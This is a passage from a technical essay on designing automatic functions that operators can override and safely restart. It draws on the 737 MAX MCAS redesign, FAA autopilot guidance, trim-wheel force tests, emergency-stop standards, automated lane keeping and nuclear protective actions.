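       angle = that sensor's reading

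2. If angle is well below the threshold:
       if active: move stabilizer nose-up by owed
       active = no, armed = yes

3. If armed and angle is above the threshold:
       armed = no, active = yes, total = 0, owed = 0
       if reference = none: reference = stabilizer position

4. If a pilot is trimming:
       owed = 0, command nothing
   Otherwise, if active and total < size(Mach, angle):
       move stabilizer nose-down at 0.27° per second
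       add the movement to total and to owed

5. If reference is set and
   reference - stabilizer position >= LIMIT:
       off = yes, stop

After 1 minute on autopilot, or 5 minutes of manual flight
below the threshold: reference = none
```

An invariant is a statement that stays true whatever sequence of inputs the program receives. Five matter here:

1. In one event, MCAS's nose-down movements never add up to more than one full command.
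2. Using the trim switch never re-arms MCAS or sets the total back to zero.
3. MCAS never drives the stabilizer further than LIMIT below the reference.
4. Once MCAS has switched off, it stays off until the end of the flight.
5. While both sensors are valid, one false high reading cannot activate MCAS by itself.

An engineer can check the second invariant by finding every line that changes the variables. Only step 3 sets the total to zero, and it runs only if MCAS is armed. Only step 2 arms MCAS, and only when the angle is low. The trim switch appears only in step 4, which neither arms MCAS nor sets the total to zero. The original logic failed this check because releasing the switch reset the function.

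### Replaying the original fault

With the new software, MCAS would have issued no commands on either the Lion Air aircraft or Ethiopian Airlines 302. Once the Lion Air aircraft's flaps came up, the comparison would have detected the faulty vane and switched MCAS off. Until then, the middle value would have followed the correct vane. The same would have happened on Ethiopian Airlines 302, where the vanes differed by almost 60 degrees.

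MCAS would also have stayed inactive if it had relied on the faulty vane alone. On both flights the vane's reading was already high when the flaps came up, so MCAS would not have detected the required rise from a low angle. The crews would still have had to deal with the stick shaker and conflicting airspeed readings.

A sensor that fails later, when MCAS is using only one vane and has already armed, is a harder test. Suppose the stabilizer starts at 5.0 units, each MCAS command is a full 2.5 degrees, and the pilot responds with two-second bursts of trim that restore 0.4 degrees. The table gives the stabilizer position in units.

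| Round | Original: after MCAS | Original: after pilot | Redesigned: after MCAS | Redesigned: after pilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 2.9 | 2.5 | 2.9 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 2.9 (no command) | 3.3 |
| 3 | 0 (at the stop) | 0.4 | 3.3 (no command) | 3.7 |

In the original logic, every short burst allowed a new command that took back far more than the pilot had restored. Each burst now improves the trim, and the pilot can undo the whole error in seven bursts. The FAA similarly notes that the design now tolerates both short and long trim inputs.

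The FAA and Boeing also tested the design on four airline crews in an engineering simulator. Each crew faced at least four of seven scenarios, which included a vane error just too small for the comparison to detect, a 40-degree error and a vane that broke off during takeoff. Four crews are too few to show how often pilots would struggle, but the new logic depends far less than the old on how pilots respond.

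### Why one command per event is not enough

If the remaining vane swings between high and low readings instead of sticking, each low reading ends the event and re-arms MCAS, and the next high reading starts a new event with a new total. Limiting MCAS to one command per event therefore no longer caps the sum of its commands.

If the pilot does nothing and the low readings last long enough, MCAS moves the stabilizer down by 2.5 degrees and back up again each time. This is unpleasant, but the error does not grow. It does grow if the pilot trims. After a full command from 5.0 to 2.5 units, a two-second burst of pilot trim brings the stabilizer back to 2.9 and resets the amount MCAS has left to reverse to zero. When the reading falls, MCAS leaves the stabilizer where it is, because it treats 2.9 as the pilot's setting. The next high reading takes the stabilizer to 0.4. The error grows by 2.1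 degrees per round, as it did with the original logic, even though the trim switch never re-arms MCAS.

The maximum command limit stops this series. If LIMIT were 3 degrees, an illustrative value, MCAS would switch off during the second command, when the stabilizer reached 2.0 units. The pilot could then restore the trim without MCAS moving the stabilizer again.

This limit would not help a pilot who fully corrected every command, as the Lion Air captain nearly did. The stabilizer would never move far enough from the reference to reach the limit, so MCAS and the pilot could keep counteracting each other for as long as the sensor oscillated. To prevent that, a designer could cap the number of events or the sum of all MCAS's movements over a longer period. Boeing's *737 MAX Software Updates* states that no known or envisioned failure would make MCAS provide multiple inputs. The sequence described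 here requires either a detected circuit failure on one side and an oscillating vane on the other, or the same oscillation in both vanes. It is probably very rare, but it is possible under the published logic.

### Hysteresis and waiting times

Hysteresis means using one threshold to start an action and a lower one to reset it. Suppose a function activates at 12 degrees and resets at 9. A reading that swings between 11 and 13 degrees activates it only once, rather than on every swing as it would with a single threshold at 12. The gap between the thresholds has to be wider than the expected noise. Hysteresis doesn't protect against a larger fault, such as a reading that swings between 8 and 13 degrees.

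A wider gap can also keep the function from responding to a second event. In this example, if the aircraft recovers from a high angle to 10 degrees and the pilot then pulls up again, the function does not respond because it has not reset. The redesigned MCAS has such a gap, since the angle has to fall sufficiently below the activation threshold before the function resets. The middle-value calculation adds a second gap. If one vane reads 4 degrees higher than the other, the calculated value starts to fall only after the true angle has dropped 4 degrees from its peak.

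A minimum waiting time limits how often a function can act, but not the total effect of its actions. With the original five-second wait, two full commands could take the stabilizer from 5 units to its stop in about 24 seconds if the pilot only tapped the switch in between. A 30-second wait would have extended this to about 49 seconds. That would have given the crew more time to find the cutout switches, but the longer pauses could also have led them to think the problem was over.

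Waiting times are more useful for checking that a condition has lasted. The vane comparison waits before switching MCAS off, so a gust that briefly separates the readings does not disable MCAS. The AOA DISAGREE alert requires a difference of more than 10 degrees for ten seconds. A lasting difference of 7 degrees would switch MCAS off and light the SPEED TRIM FAIL warning, but it would be too small to trigger AOA DISAGREE.

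The old five-second wait ran whether or not the aircraft or the sensor had returned to normal. The stabilizer reference is renewed only after the measured angle has stayed below the threshold for five minutes. This five-minute timer depends on the sensor's measurements, so it can be no more reliable than the sensor.

### Do the limits remove the benefit?

Regulators certified the 737 MAX with MCAS because the aircraft needs it to meet the rules on column force. If a limit stops the stabilizer too early, the column may again feel too light near a stall. An augmentation system may also need more authority in some parts of the flight envelope than in others, and Leeham News notes that varying that authority is harder with conventional controls than with fly-by-wire. A limit of 0.6 degrees at all speeds would have made a false MCAS command much easier to counter, but it would probably have been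 too small at low speed, where the stabilizer has less effect.

The redesign avoids most of this problem because MCAS needs only one command to respond to a real high-angle event. Boeing kept the original activation thresholds and the 2.5-degree maximum for normal operation. It also extended MCAS to lower Mach numbers, which improved the column force on the approach to a stall. Boeing could show this improvement only by analysis, because an aircraft reaches those speeds only when it is very light and at low altitude, where testing a stall would be unsafe.

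Two commenters on the FAA's order worried that a single activation would leave MCAS unavailable later in the flight. The FAA replied that the limit applies to each event, so MCAS can act again after the angle of attack has returned to normal. Another commenter asked whether the angle of attack could rise too fast for MCAS to keep up. The concern is reasonable because a full command still takes more than nine seconds. The FAA replied that it had tested the rate of response and found that MCAS performed as intended.

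The families of the Ethiopian Airlines victims and others wanted a third source of angle-of-attack data so that MCAS could keep working after one sensor failed. The FAA requires a function to survive a single failure only if the aircraft cannot fly and land safely without it. It compares MCAS to an engine on a twin-engine aircraft, which needs both engines to meet all the rules but must be able to land safely with one. EASA also found in its own flight tests that the aircraft needs MCAS for full compliance but remains stable without it.

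The objection is stronger for a function that the aircraft cannot safely lose, or that needs large or repeated movements to work. Let A_need be the largest total movement required in a genuine emergency, and A_safe the largest false movement that the operator can reliably counter. A suitable limit has to satisfy

A_need ≤ limit ≤ A_safe

Such a limit exists for MCAS, although both values change with speed. If A_need is greater than A_safe, no limit can both preserve the benefit and keep a false activation controllable. The designer then has to change the vehicle so that the function needs less authority, give the operator more power to counter it, or add enough independent sensors and computers to make a false activation extremely improbable.

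## How should an operator be able to stop it, and what should let it start again?

An operator should be able to stop an automatic function quickly and still have powered control to undo what it did. The 737 MAX's cutout switches stopped MCAS at once, but they also cut off the pilots' electric trim. A function that stopped because it finished its task can re-arm by itself, but one that the operator switched off should stay off until it receives a deliberate instruction to restart.

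### Ways to interrupt the automation

A pilot can overpower some functions by pushing or pulling harder than they do. The pilot does not need to know which function is acting, and overpowering it can work even if a fault prevents it from disengaging. For large helicopters, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Automatic pilot and flight guidance system* (2024) requires that one pilot be able to overpower the autopilot. However, an overpowered function stays engaged and may keep acting through another control, as the autopilots did at Nagoya and off Shetland.

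A designer can avoid this by making the function disengage when it senses the pilot's force or a trim input, so that the pilot's instinctive reaction switches it off. SKYbrary's *SE032* summarizes a safety recommendation that autopilots in new aircraft designs yield to significant manual force. It also covers the autopilot's own monitors, which should not disconnect it while it is properly correcting a deviation, because unnecessary disconnection has risks too.

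A quick-release button is harder to trigger by mistake, because a pilot normally presses it only to switch the autopilot off. But the pilot has to know that the autopilot is on, and the Loganair commander believed that lightning had already disconnected it.

A cutout switch breaks the electrical path to the motor or to some of its commands. It can stop a fault in the computers or wiring that a button might not. But the pilot has to take a hand off the controls to reach the switch, and using it disables everything that depends on the same path.

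The operator can sometimes also stop the function by taking the vehicle out of the condition that arms it. MCAS works only with the flaps up, so two commenters on the FAA's 2020 order proposed extending the flaps as a remedy for an MCAS failure. The FAA declined because extending them at high speed could damage them and make the aircraft harder to control. A pilot countering a nose-down command is likely to be gaining speed, so this remedy would become more dangerous the longer the pilot waited.

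### What the FAA counts as an override

The FAA's *Approval of Flight Guidance Systems* (AC 25.1329-1C, amended 2016) defines an override as an action the crew takes with the intention of preventing, opposing or altering what an engaged function is doing. A force sensor cannot measure intention, so the designer has to choose how much force counts as intentional.

Under the guidance, the autopilot should disengage when one pilot or both together apply a "significant" force, meaning one consistent with an intention to overpower it. A gentle bump to the column as a pilot gets into the seat should not disengage the autopilot.

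The guidance gives 25 pounds at the column or wheel as an example of a significant force. The FAA has found this level suitable on some aircraft types outside the approach, but it is not a general requirement. The agency has accepted higher forces for some approaches, landings and go-arounds, because an accidental disconnection close to the ground would be more dangerous. Sidesticks may need different values. The force that disconnects the autopilot can also differ from the force that first moves the elevator, so a pilot may be able to change the aircraft's path while the autopilot stays on.

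The autopilot can oppose a pilot unnoticed when the pilot pushes hard enough to move the aircraft but not hard enough to disconnect the autopilot. Suppose the autopilot disconnects at 25 pounds of force and the pilot steadily pushes with 20. If the automatic trim responds by moving the stabilizer at 0.2 degrees per second, the stabilizer will be 6 degrees out of place after 30 seconds. Letting go, pressing the quick-release button or pushing a little harder then exposes the whole error.

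eCFR's *Flight guidance system*, the US government's online text of section 25.1329, is the regulation behind the guidance. It states that the autopilot may not create a potential hazard when the crew applies an override force. The guidance applies this general rule to sustained forces below the threshold, with opposing automatic trim as its example. Since it rules out only trim that would make the aircraft move unacceptably on disengagement, it permits a small opposing trim movement, but clearly not one as large as at Nagoya.

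The guidance also allows an autopilot that never disengages in response to force, provided that overriding it creates no hazard, even if the pilot abruptly lets go. Manufacturers may rely partly on an alert and a crew procedure to meet this condition. These can be weak protection, as in the case of the Saab 2000, whose commander did not understand its alerts. If the autopilot instead stops trimming against the pilot, the pilot does not have to interpret anything.

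The guidance is more relaxed for automatic thrust. A pilot must be able to move the thrust levers against it with one hand, but the function may stay engaged when they do. This can be safe partly because the pilot's hand is on the control that sets the thrust, and there is no second control, like the stabilizer, on which an opposing effort can build up unseen.

### Buttons, backups and circuit breakers

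Each pilot must have a quick-release button for the autopilot on the control wheel or its equivalent. The pilot must be able to use it with one hand on the wheel and the other on the thrust levers, and should be able to find it by touch without changing grip. The FAA asks designers to consider whether a pilot can still reach it when the wheel is far from its normal position or the forces on it are high. A pilot is most likely to need the button while struggling with the controls.

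The button itself can fail. The regulation requires manufacturers to assess what would happen if the autopilot did not disengage on command. Where this assessment shows the need for a backup, the guidance calls for checking whether it is independent of the button, whether both pilots can reach it, and whether it could fail without anyone noticing. It lists three acceptable backups: moving the engagement control to "off", using a disengage bar on the mode panel, and pressing the trim switch on the yoke.

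The guidance rejects circuit breakers as a way to stop the automation but doesn't explain why. The FAA gave several reasons in 2020, when pilots' unions asked for a procedure to silence a false stick shaker by pulling its breaker. Not every pilot could conveniently reach the breakers from a normal seated position. Looking for one would distract the crew from flying, the extra steps would lengthen an already long checklist, and pulling the wrong breaker could create another hazard. The same objections apply to an autopilot that is moving the controls, and the crew would have even less time to find the breaker.

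The FAA also accepts designs that inhibit the trim switches while the autopilot is on. A pilot who presses one to relieve a heavy column, as the pilots of the A300 and the Saab did, then gets no response and may conclude that the trim has failed. Inhibiting the switches is safer if a firm push on the column disengages the autopilot, because the pilot can then still stop it by instinct.

Stopping the autopilot can also surprise the crew if it has been countering a steady disturbance, such as uneven ice or a trim fault. The guidance recommends "bark before bite", meaning that an alert should warn the pilots early enough for them to take hold of the controls and disconnect the autopilot before it disconnects itself. The preferred behavior in the guidance is for the autopilot to stay engaged while the aircraft is out of trim. This is consistent with the advice on force disconnection, because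 a pilot who is pushing hard already has hands on the controls, whereas a crew watching the autopilot counter a disturbance may not.

After any disengagement, both pilots must receive visual and audible warnings that they cannot confuse with any others. The sound should continue until a pilot silences it, for example by pressing the quick-release button again.

### When the off switch removes the operator's own control

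These autopilot provisions did not give pilots a button to stop MCAS, which worked in manual flight. satcom.guru's *connecting dots from command to action* (2019) argues that augmentation systems should have an off switch, and notes that the stabilizer cutout turned off MCAS but also disabled the main electric trim.

The two uses of the trim motor are hard to separate completely. A switch that disabled only MCAS would not stop a false command from the autopilot, and one that blocked every computer command would not stop a damaged wire from running the motor. Cutting all power to the motor stops it in all of these cases, but then the pilots have to move the stabilizer by hand.

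On the 737 NG, the generation before the MAX, the "auto" cutout switch blocked the computers' trim commands and the "main" cutout switch blocked the pilots'. On the MAX, Boeing wired the two switches in series, as a primary and a backup, so either one cuts off all electric trim. If the first switch sticks, the second can still stop the motor. But the pilots can no longer block the computers' commands while still trimming with their thumb switches.

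Many commenters asked the FAA to restore the older 737 NG's switch arrangement, which would have let a crew stop MCAS and then trim the nose back up electrically. But according to the FAA, both relevant NG checklists told pilots to move both switches to CUTOUT, so a crew would have kept electric trim only if it understood the switch labels and departed from the checklist.

The FAA also declined requests for a separate MCAS switch. It replied that the new software automatically disables MCAS when it detects certain faults, leaving the thumb switches working, and that the limits on MCAS keep the aircraft controllable with the column. This is a good answer for the faults that the software detects. A separate MCAS switch would not help in a runaway that the software cannot stop, such as one caused by wiring. The case for the NG's "auto" switch is stronger, because it would stop false computer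 commands that the monitors miss, and the crew would not have to work out which function had sent them. The Lion Air pilots could not have chosen a switch for MCAS, because they did not know that MCAS existed.

The MAX also gives limited feedback after a crew uses the cutout switches. No light comes on to confirm that MCAS is off. If a computer later commands the speed trim or MCAS and the motor does not move, possibly several minutes after the cutout, the master caution and SPEED TRIM FAIL lights come on, which makes the crew's own action look like a system failure.

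### How hard the trim wheel was to turn

A hand-operated backup is useful only if the pilots can move it in the conditions where they need it. Ethiopian investigators tested the MAX's trim wheel after the crash of flight 302. *Ethiopian interim report on Max 737* (Magnis, 2020), a post on a pilots' forum, reproduces the results, partly in paraphrase.

The first tests used a training simulator with the stabilizer about 2.5 units out of trim, as it was on the accident flight. At 220 knots the tester could barely move the wheel and could not complete one turn. At 250 and 300 knots it did not move at all. Aviation Week's *ET302 Interim Report Fingers MAX Flight-Control System, Offers No Analysis* similarly reports that the wheel was "not movable" above 220 knots with a mistrim of 2.5 degrees or more.

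The second set used a flight-control test rig with instruments that measured the force.

| Condition | Mistrim | Force on the wheel | What the testers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the ground | None | 9.3 lb | Easy to turn |
| 250 knots, 12,000 ft | None | 15 lb | Manageable with one hand |
| 340 knots, 12,000 ft | None | 21 lb | Jerky and straining; the effort affected speech |
| 340 knots, 15,000 ft | 1.5 units | 30 to 40 lb | Impossible with one hand; possible but awkward with two |

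The first three results fit a simple model, in which a fixed resistance of 9.3 pounds adds to an air load that grows with the square of the speed. Taking the air load from the 250-knot test, the model predicts

9.3 + (15 − 9.3) × (340/250)² ≈ 20 pounds

at 340 knots, close to the measured 21.

The rig could reproduce only 1.5 of the accident's 2.5 units of mistrim. If the force kept rising in proportion to the mistrim, it would have reached about 36 to 53 pounds at 340 knots, and the aircraft was flying faster than that. At 15 turns of the wheel per unit, undoing the 2.3 units that MCAS had left would have taken about 35 turns. Electric trim would have done it in 11 or 12 seconds.

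satcom.guru's *Trim Cutout with Severe Out-of-Trim Stabilizer can be difficult to recover* (2019) describes a technique, which Boeing once published, for moving a heavily loaded wheel. The pilots briefly release the column to reduce the load on the stabilizer, turn the wheel while the load is lower, and then pull the nose up again. They repeat this "roller coaster" until the aircraft is back in trim. The nose drops during each release, so the technique costs height, which a crew shortly after take-off may not have. AVweb's *Rollercoaster Technique Could Have Helped 737 MAX Crews* suggests on the basis of simulator runs that the Ethiopian aircraft was too fast and too far out of trim for the wheel alone to restore it.

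The FAA nevertheless found the wheel acceptable on the redesigned aircraft, concluding that using it takes no exceptional strength or skill. It analysed the forces at different speeds and degrees of mistrim, measured the strength of a range of men and women, and flew tests up to the maximum operating speed. Its finding is compatible with the Ethiopian results because the redesigned aircraft's software limits how far out of trim a false command can leave it. The FAA tested well beyond that limit, but its reply to commenters gives no forces to compare with those from the rig.

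Pilots may also avoid needing the manual trim wheel if they trim the aircraft electrically before they cut power to the electric trim. The revised runaway stabilizer checklist includes steps to keep the column and wheel forces manageable, and its last resort is to grasp the trim wheel and hold it still.

### Releasing an emergency stop

ISO 13850 (2015), the international standard on emergency stops for machinery, requires the stop command to stay in force until a person deliberately releases the device. Releasing it must not restart the machine but only make a restart possible, and the operator then has to give a separate start command.

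Releasing an emergency stop button should not restart the machine. Suppose a worker's sleeve catches in a conveyor and a colleague presses the button, which latches down. If releasing the button started the belt, someone who didn't know the worker was caught could injure them. Requiring a separate action to start the belt gives someone a reason to check that the machine is clear. Machinery engineers call releasing the button a "reset", but in the sense used for MCAS, a function has reset only when it is free to act again.

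The original MCAS did almost the opposite, because releasing the trim switch started the countdown to its next command. The comparison is not exact, since pilots use the trim switch hundreds of times in ordinary flying and do not regard it as an emergency stop. But that routine use also made its release a poor signal for a restart, because it did not show whether the pilot wanted MCAS back.

The cutout switches came closer to an emergency stop because they stayed where the pilots left them. But moving them back restored both the pilots' electric trim and MCAS together, as the crew of Ethiopian 302 found. Under the machinery principle, restoring power to the motor would have given the pilots back their electric trim, but MCAS would have stayed off until someone switched it on separately.

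Machinery rules also address the loss of power that is still useful. The European Union's Machinery Directive of 2006 requires an emergency stop to halt the dangerous process without creating additional risks and, where necessary, to allow protective movements, such as opening a press that has trapped someone's hand. The electrical standard IEC 60204-1 distinguishes a stop that removes power immediately from one that uses power to brake the machine and then removes it. An emergency stop may use either, depending on the hazard. The MAX's cutout removes power immediately, although the aircraft often needed one more powered movement to make it safe.

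### Taking over from an automated car

UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping, in which the car steers and controls its own speed on motorways and similar roads without the driver watching the road. Under the regulation, the driver can override the system by turning the steering wheel with enough force, for long enough, to pass a threshold meant to exclude accidental touches. The driver can also override its speed control by braking harder than the system does. If the driver is holding the wheel, either action normally switches the system off.

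If a driver presses a pedal without holding the wheel, switching off at once would leave nobody steering, so the system keeps steering and prompts the driver to take over. The manufacturer must also protect the off switch against accidental use, for example by requiring a double press, and must make sure that the driver has control of the steering when the system stops. The regulation lets the system reduce or suppress driver input that would cause an imminent collision.

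After switching off, the system must not silently hand over to another function that continuously steers or controls the speed. Otherwise a driver might think the car is fully under manual control while part of the automation is still acting, much as the Loganair pilots did. Emergency braking and other collision protection stay available.

Lane keeping can start again only if the driver deliberately switches it on and all of the following conditions are met. The driver must be in the seat, belted and available to take over, the system must have no relevant fault, and the road and weather must be suitable.

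The regulation is stricter after the car makes an emergency stop by itself. If the driver does not respond to a request to take over, the system eventually performs a minimum risk manoeuvre, slowing the car to a standstill. It then switches off, and the car may not move away without manual input. The driver cannot use automated lane keeping again until the engine, or its electric equivalent, has been switched off and restarted. A driver who has just failed to respond may be ill or asleep, and one button press is weak evidence that they have recovered.

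### Why a nuclear protective action runs to completion

IEEE 603, a standard for the safety systems of nuclear power stations, requires a protective action to continue to completion once it has begun, whether a sensor or an operator started it. Under the 1991 edition, which US regulations adopted, an operator must take a separate, deliberate action to return the equipment to normal, even if the sensor readings have already recovered.

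The readings may have recovered only because the protection is working. If a pipe leaks and the pressure in the reactor falls, pumps inject water, which may raise the pressure again. A system that then switched the pumps off could let the pressure fall and have to restart them. The reactor also needs cooling after the nuclear reaction stops, because the radioactive material in the fuel continues to produce heat. An hour after shutdown, this heat is still roughly 1.5 per cent of full power, or 45 megawatts in a reactor that produces 3,000 megawatts of heat.

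The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Bulletin 80-06 (1980) dealt with plants where resetting a safety signal could undo the protection. At the North Anna power station in Virginia, operators pressed the reset buttons after a safety injection, and some ventilation dampers moved from their emergency positions back to normal without a separate command. The Commission told operators of nuclear plants to check their circuit diagrams and then test the installed equipment to confirm that it stayed in emergency mode after a reset.

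The nuclear and machinery rules differ because the equipment they cover has different safe states. A conveyor is normally safe when stationary, so the latch holds it off, whereas a damaged reactor is safe only while cooling continues, so the latch holds the protection on. In both cases, the equipment stays in the safer state until a person deliberately changes it.

The earlier comparison of L, the expected harm of losing a function, with E, the harm of a false action, gives the same result. For emergency cooling, L can include a melted core, while E is often lost electricity and wear on the equipment, so L/E can be greater than one. An automatic shut-off is justified only if the probability that the action is false exceeds L/E, so in such cases no degree of suspicion is enough.

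IEEE 603 prevents the protection from ending by accident but lets operators end it deliberately. It also allows devices that protect the equipment itself, such as one that trips an overheating motor. An injection that nobody could stop might overfill the system or damage pumps needed later.

### Restart by state, time or consent

In a restart by state, the automation can act again only after the vehicle or process has returned to a specified condition, as with the redesigned MCAS after a high angle of attack. This method suits dangers that may recur, because the function is ready again without adding to the operator's work. Its weakness is that it depends on the sensor, as in the earlier example of the oscillating vane.

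Restarting automatically after a set time is reasonable when the cause of the stop usually disappears by itself. On overhead power lines, lightning or a falling branch often causes a brief fault that clears once the current stops. Automatic breakers restore the power after a short delay, but if the fault remains after a few attempts, they lock open until someone intervenes. The original MCAS also restarted after a delay, but with no limit on the number of attempts.

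Restart by consent requires the operator to take an action that serves only to restart the function. It is the right default after the operator has disengaged a function, because the software cannot determine whether the operator's reason for doing so still applies. It works less well after a detected fault, since the operator may not know whether the fault remains. When the redesigned MCAS shuts off because the vanes disagree, the pilots cannot restore it, and the airline must repair the system before the aircraft flies again.

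| Why the function stopped | What should allow it to act again |
|---|---|
| It completed its task | A measured return to normal conditions |
| A brief disturbance interrupted it | A delay, with a limit on the number of attempts |
| The operator disengaged it | A separate, deliberate action, with conditions still suitable |
| A monitor found a lasting fault | Repair or a successful test |

An override without disengagement is hard to place in the table, because the operator may want only a brief change. An autopilot can stop trimming while the pilot pushes and resume afterwards if the aircraft is still close to its target and in trim. If the pilot has pushed hard or for a long time, it is safer to treat the override as a disengagement and wait for the pilot's consent.

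Requiring consent before a function restarts leaves operators without its help when they do not realize that it is off. A crew that has forgotten about its speed, for example, cannot be expected to ask for help with it, so the FAA accepts automatic thrust that "wakes up" and engages itself to prevent an unsafe speed. The transition must cause no more than a minor disturbance, and the crew should be able to see that the function has engaged and why.

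## Can the design rely on the operator to notice and respond in time?

A design can rely on the operator only if ordinary operators have shown that they respond correctly to the fault as it actually appears. Boeing assumed that pilots would immediately recognize a false MCAS command and counter it with trim. On each of the three flights in which a faulty sensor triggered MCAS, the first command ran for nine or ten seconds, about its full length, before the crew used the trim switches.

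### How the crew's response enters a safety assessment

Early in a safety assessment, the manufacturer lists the ways each function can fail and gives each failure a severity class, a step called a functional hazard assessment. The class depends partly on how the crew responds. A false command that moves the stabilizer 2.5 degrees nose-down causes a brief disturbance if the pilot promptly trims it back, but the crew may lose the aircraft if nobody does and more commands follow. A manufacturer that is allowed to assume the pilot will respond promptly can choose a milder class.

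The class then determines how reliable the equipment has to be. NTSB chairman Sumwalt (2019) told the US Senate in *Aviation Safety and the Future of Boeing's 737 MAX* that Boeing had rated a false activation of MCAS in the normal flight envelope as "major", even if MCAS used its full authority. The FAA tolerates a major failure about once in 100,000 flight hours, a limit that a single angle-of-attack sensor could plausibly meet. A catastrophic rating would have ruled out a single sensor, so the assumption about pilots helped determine how many sensors MCAS used.

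A short calculation shows how much weight this assumption carried. Let λ be the rate of false activations per flight hour and u the probability that a crew fails to respond in time. If every such failure ends in a crash, crashes occur at a rate of λu. With the illustrative sensor error rate used earlier, λ = 10⁻⁵, the catastrophic limit requires

u ≤ 10⁻⁹ ÷ 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻⁴

No more than one crew in 10,000 could be allowed to get the response wrong. Safety assessments do not normally include this calculation, because the FAA considers it infeasible to estimate the probability of crew errors. A manufacturer that counts on the crew's response in its assessment is in effect assuming that crews never get it wrong (u = 0).

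Simulator tests cannot establish such a low figure. If n crews face the failure and all of them cope, the result shows with 95 per cent confidence only that u is below about 3/n. Twenty successful crews would be consistent with a failure rate as high as about 15 per cent, and showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 crews. Engineers therefore have to argue from the nature of the task. The argument is good if the symptom is unmistakable and the remedy is something pilots do every day. Boeing believed that both were true of MCAS.

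### What Boeing assumed about pilots

Boeing told the NTSB that it applied four assumptions to flight controls on all its models. The first was that pilots would readily recognize an uncommanded movement and could counter it by moving the controls in the normal way, without a special procedure. The second was that this would take no exceptional skill or strength. The third was that pilots would act immediately to remove any extra force on the controls, by trimming or by changing the aircraft's configuration or flight conditions. The fourth was that trained crews would carry out memorized procedures.

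The assumption about trimming came from FAA flight-test guidance, which treats the force a pilot must hold after a failure as short-lived because the pilot will trim it away. This is reasonable for a failure that happens once and leaves a steady force on the column. For MCAS, it meant expecting pilots to restore the full 2.5 degrees after each command. A pilot who trimmed for only two seconds would not meet that expectation, even though trimming so briefly is not unusual.

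In a 2019 presentation to the NTSB, Boeing gave three reasons for the "major" rating:

- Pilots would notice unintended trim from the moving trim wheel, the change in flight path or the heavier column.
- They could return to level flight using either the column alone or the trim.
- They would recognize continuous nose-down trim as a runaway stabilizer and follow that procedure.

Pilots could counter one MCAS command with the column alone, but the FAA later found that several commands together could exceed what the elevator can counter. The third reason applies to continuous stabilizer movement, but MCAS stopped whenever a pilot trimmed, then waited five seconds before it could act again.

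### Where the four seconds came from

Assessments of this kind often allow the pilot about four seconds. *Boeing 737 MAX Related Reports & Recommendations* (2023), by a human factors group at the General Aviation Manufacturers Association, traces the figure to FAA guidance for test pilots. After a simulated autopilot or flight control failure, the test pilot waits at least one second to represent recognition, then another one to three seconds to represent reaction, depending on the phase of flight. The rule on out-of-trim flight similarly uses a three-second movement of the trim.

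These waits are part of a test method. The test pilot knows which failure is coming and how to correct it, but delays the correction so that the aircraft strays about as far as it would if the pilot first had to notice the failure. The Joint Authorities Technical Review observed that manufacturers seemed to treat the waits as a prediction that airline pilots would respond correctly within four seconds. The panel identified no studies that supported the figures. Manufacturers had to justify their assumed recognition time only if it was shorter than one second.

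Whether pilots responded in four seconds or ten made a large difference with MCAS. The table uses MCAS's nose-down rate of 0.27 degrees per second and the pilots' slower rate of about 0.2 degrees per second.

| Time before the pilot uses the trim switch | Nose-down movement | Pilot trim needed to undo it |
|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 0.54° | 2.7 seconds |
| 4 seconds | 1.08° | 5.4 seconds |
| 9.3 seconds or more | 2.5° | 12.5 seconds |

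On Ethiopian Airlines 302, the captain first trimmed about 12 seconds after the MCAS command began and three seconds after it ended. He had already pulled back on the column, which counts as a response under Boeing's first assumption. But pulling back neither stopped MCAS nor returned the stabilizer to its earlier position.

Experiments also suggest that four seconds is optimistic. GAMA cites three FAA studies, published between 1997 and 2005, in which general aviation pilots took many seconds, and sometimes many minutes, to recognize and respond to malfunctions. Those pilots have less training than airline crews, so the results may not apply to airline crews. In *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events*, Casner, Geven and Williams (2013) tested 18 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with stalls, wind shear and engine failures, sometimes presented as in routine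 training and sometimes unexpectedly. The pilots handled the familiar versions well and similarly, but their responses to the unexpected versions were less appropriate and varied widely. According to GAMA, response times were substantially longer than the FAA's guidance assumes, even for the expected events.

Eighteen pilots are too few to measure how often very slow responses occur. But the experiment shows that a prompt response to an event in a training exercise is poor evidence that the response to the same event will be prompt in service.

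### What the simulator tests left out

Boeing had evidence that a slow response to MCAS could be disastrous. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, a Boeing test pilot in a 2012 simulator session took more than ten seconds to respond to a false activation and found the condition catastrophic. Boeing's record of the test gives a typical response time of about four seconds and attributes the finding to the pilot's inability to stop the aircraft from overspeeding after the slow response. The committee condemns Boeing for not telling the FAA about the result, but acknowledges that Boeing had no obligation to do so.

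Knowing that pilots typically respond in four seconds is little help in estimating how many will take ten. Response times usually have a long tail, because a few people misread the situation completely. Suppose the median is four seconds and one pilot in six takes more than eight. If the times follow a lognormal distribution, a common model for skewed data, about one pilot in ten takes more than ten seconds. This spread is invented, but even a much narrower one would miss the target of one in 10,000. The test pilot's slow response was a warning of that tail, but Boeing kept the rating that fitted the typical pilot.

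The tests behind the rating also left out most of what a crew would see and hear. As Sumwalt told the Senate, Boeing made the simulator's stabilizer move at the speed and for the duration of an MCAS command. The test pilots saw the trim wheel turn, felt the column grow heavier and noticed the nose going down. The simulator did not reproduce the false angle-of-attack reading that could cause the command, so the pilots had no stick shaker and no warnings that the airspeeds and altitudes disagreed. In March 2016, when Boeing decided to revise MCAS for low speeds, pilots evaluated the hazard again in a motion simulator, and the hazard's classification did not change.

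Boeing explained that it tested the movement alone because it wanted to measure the response to an unintended command whatever its cause. This makes some sense, because a computer fault could trigger MCAS without setting off the other warnings. But the most likely cause was a vane stuck at a high value, which would also set off most of those warnings. A crew facing that fault would almost always have to respond amid these distractions, which is harder than responding to the movement alone.

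### Why repeated trim did not look like a runaway

On both accident flights the stick shaker started around lift-off, well before MCAS acted, so the crews already had a problem to explain when the nose began to drop. *Dealing With Unexpected Events on the Flight Deck* (Landman, Groen, van Paassen and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes startle from surprise. Startle is a brief, involuntary reaction to something sudden and intense, such as a loud noise. Surprise is the discovery that events do not fit one's understanding of the situation, and it lasts until the person finds an explanation that does. Stress makes it harder to replace one explanation with another.

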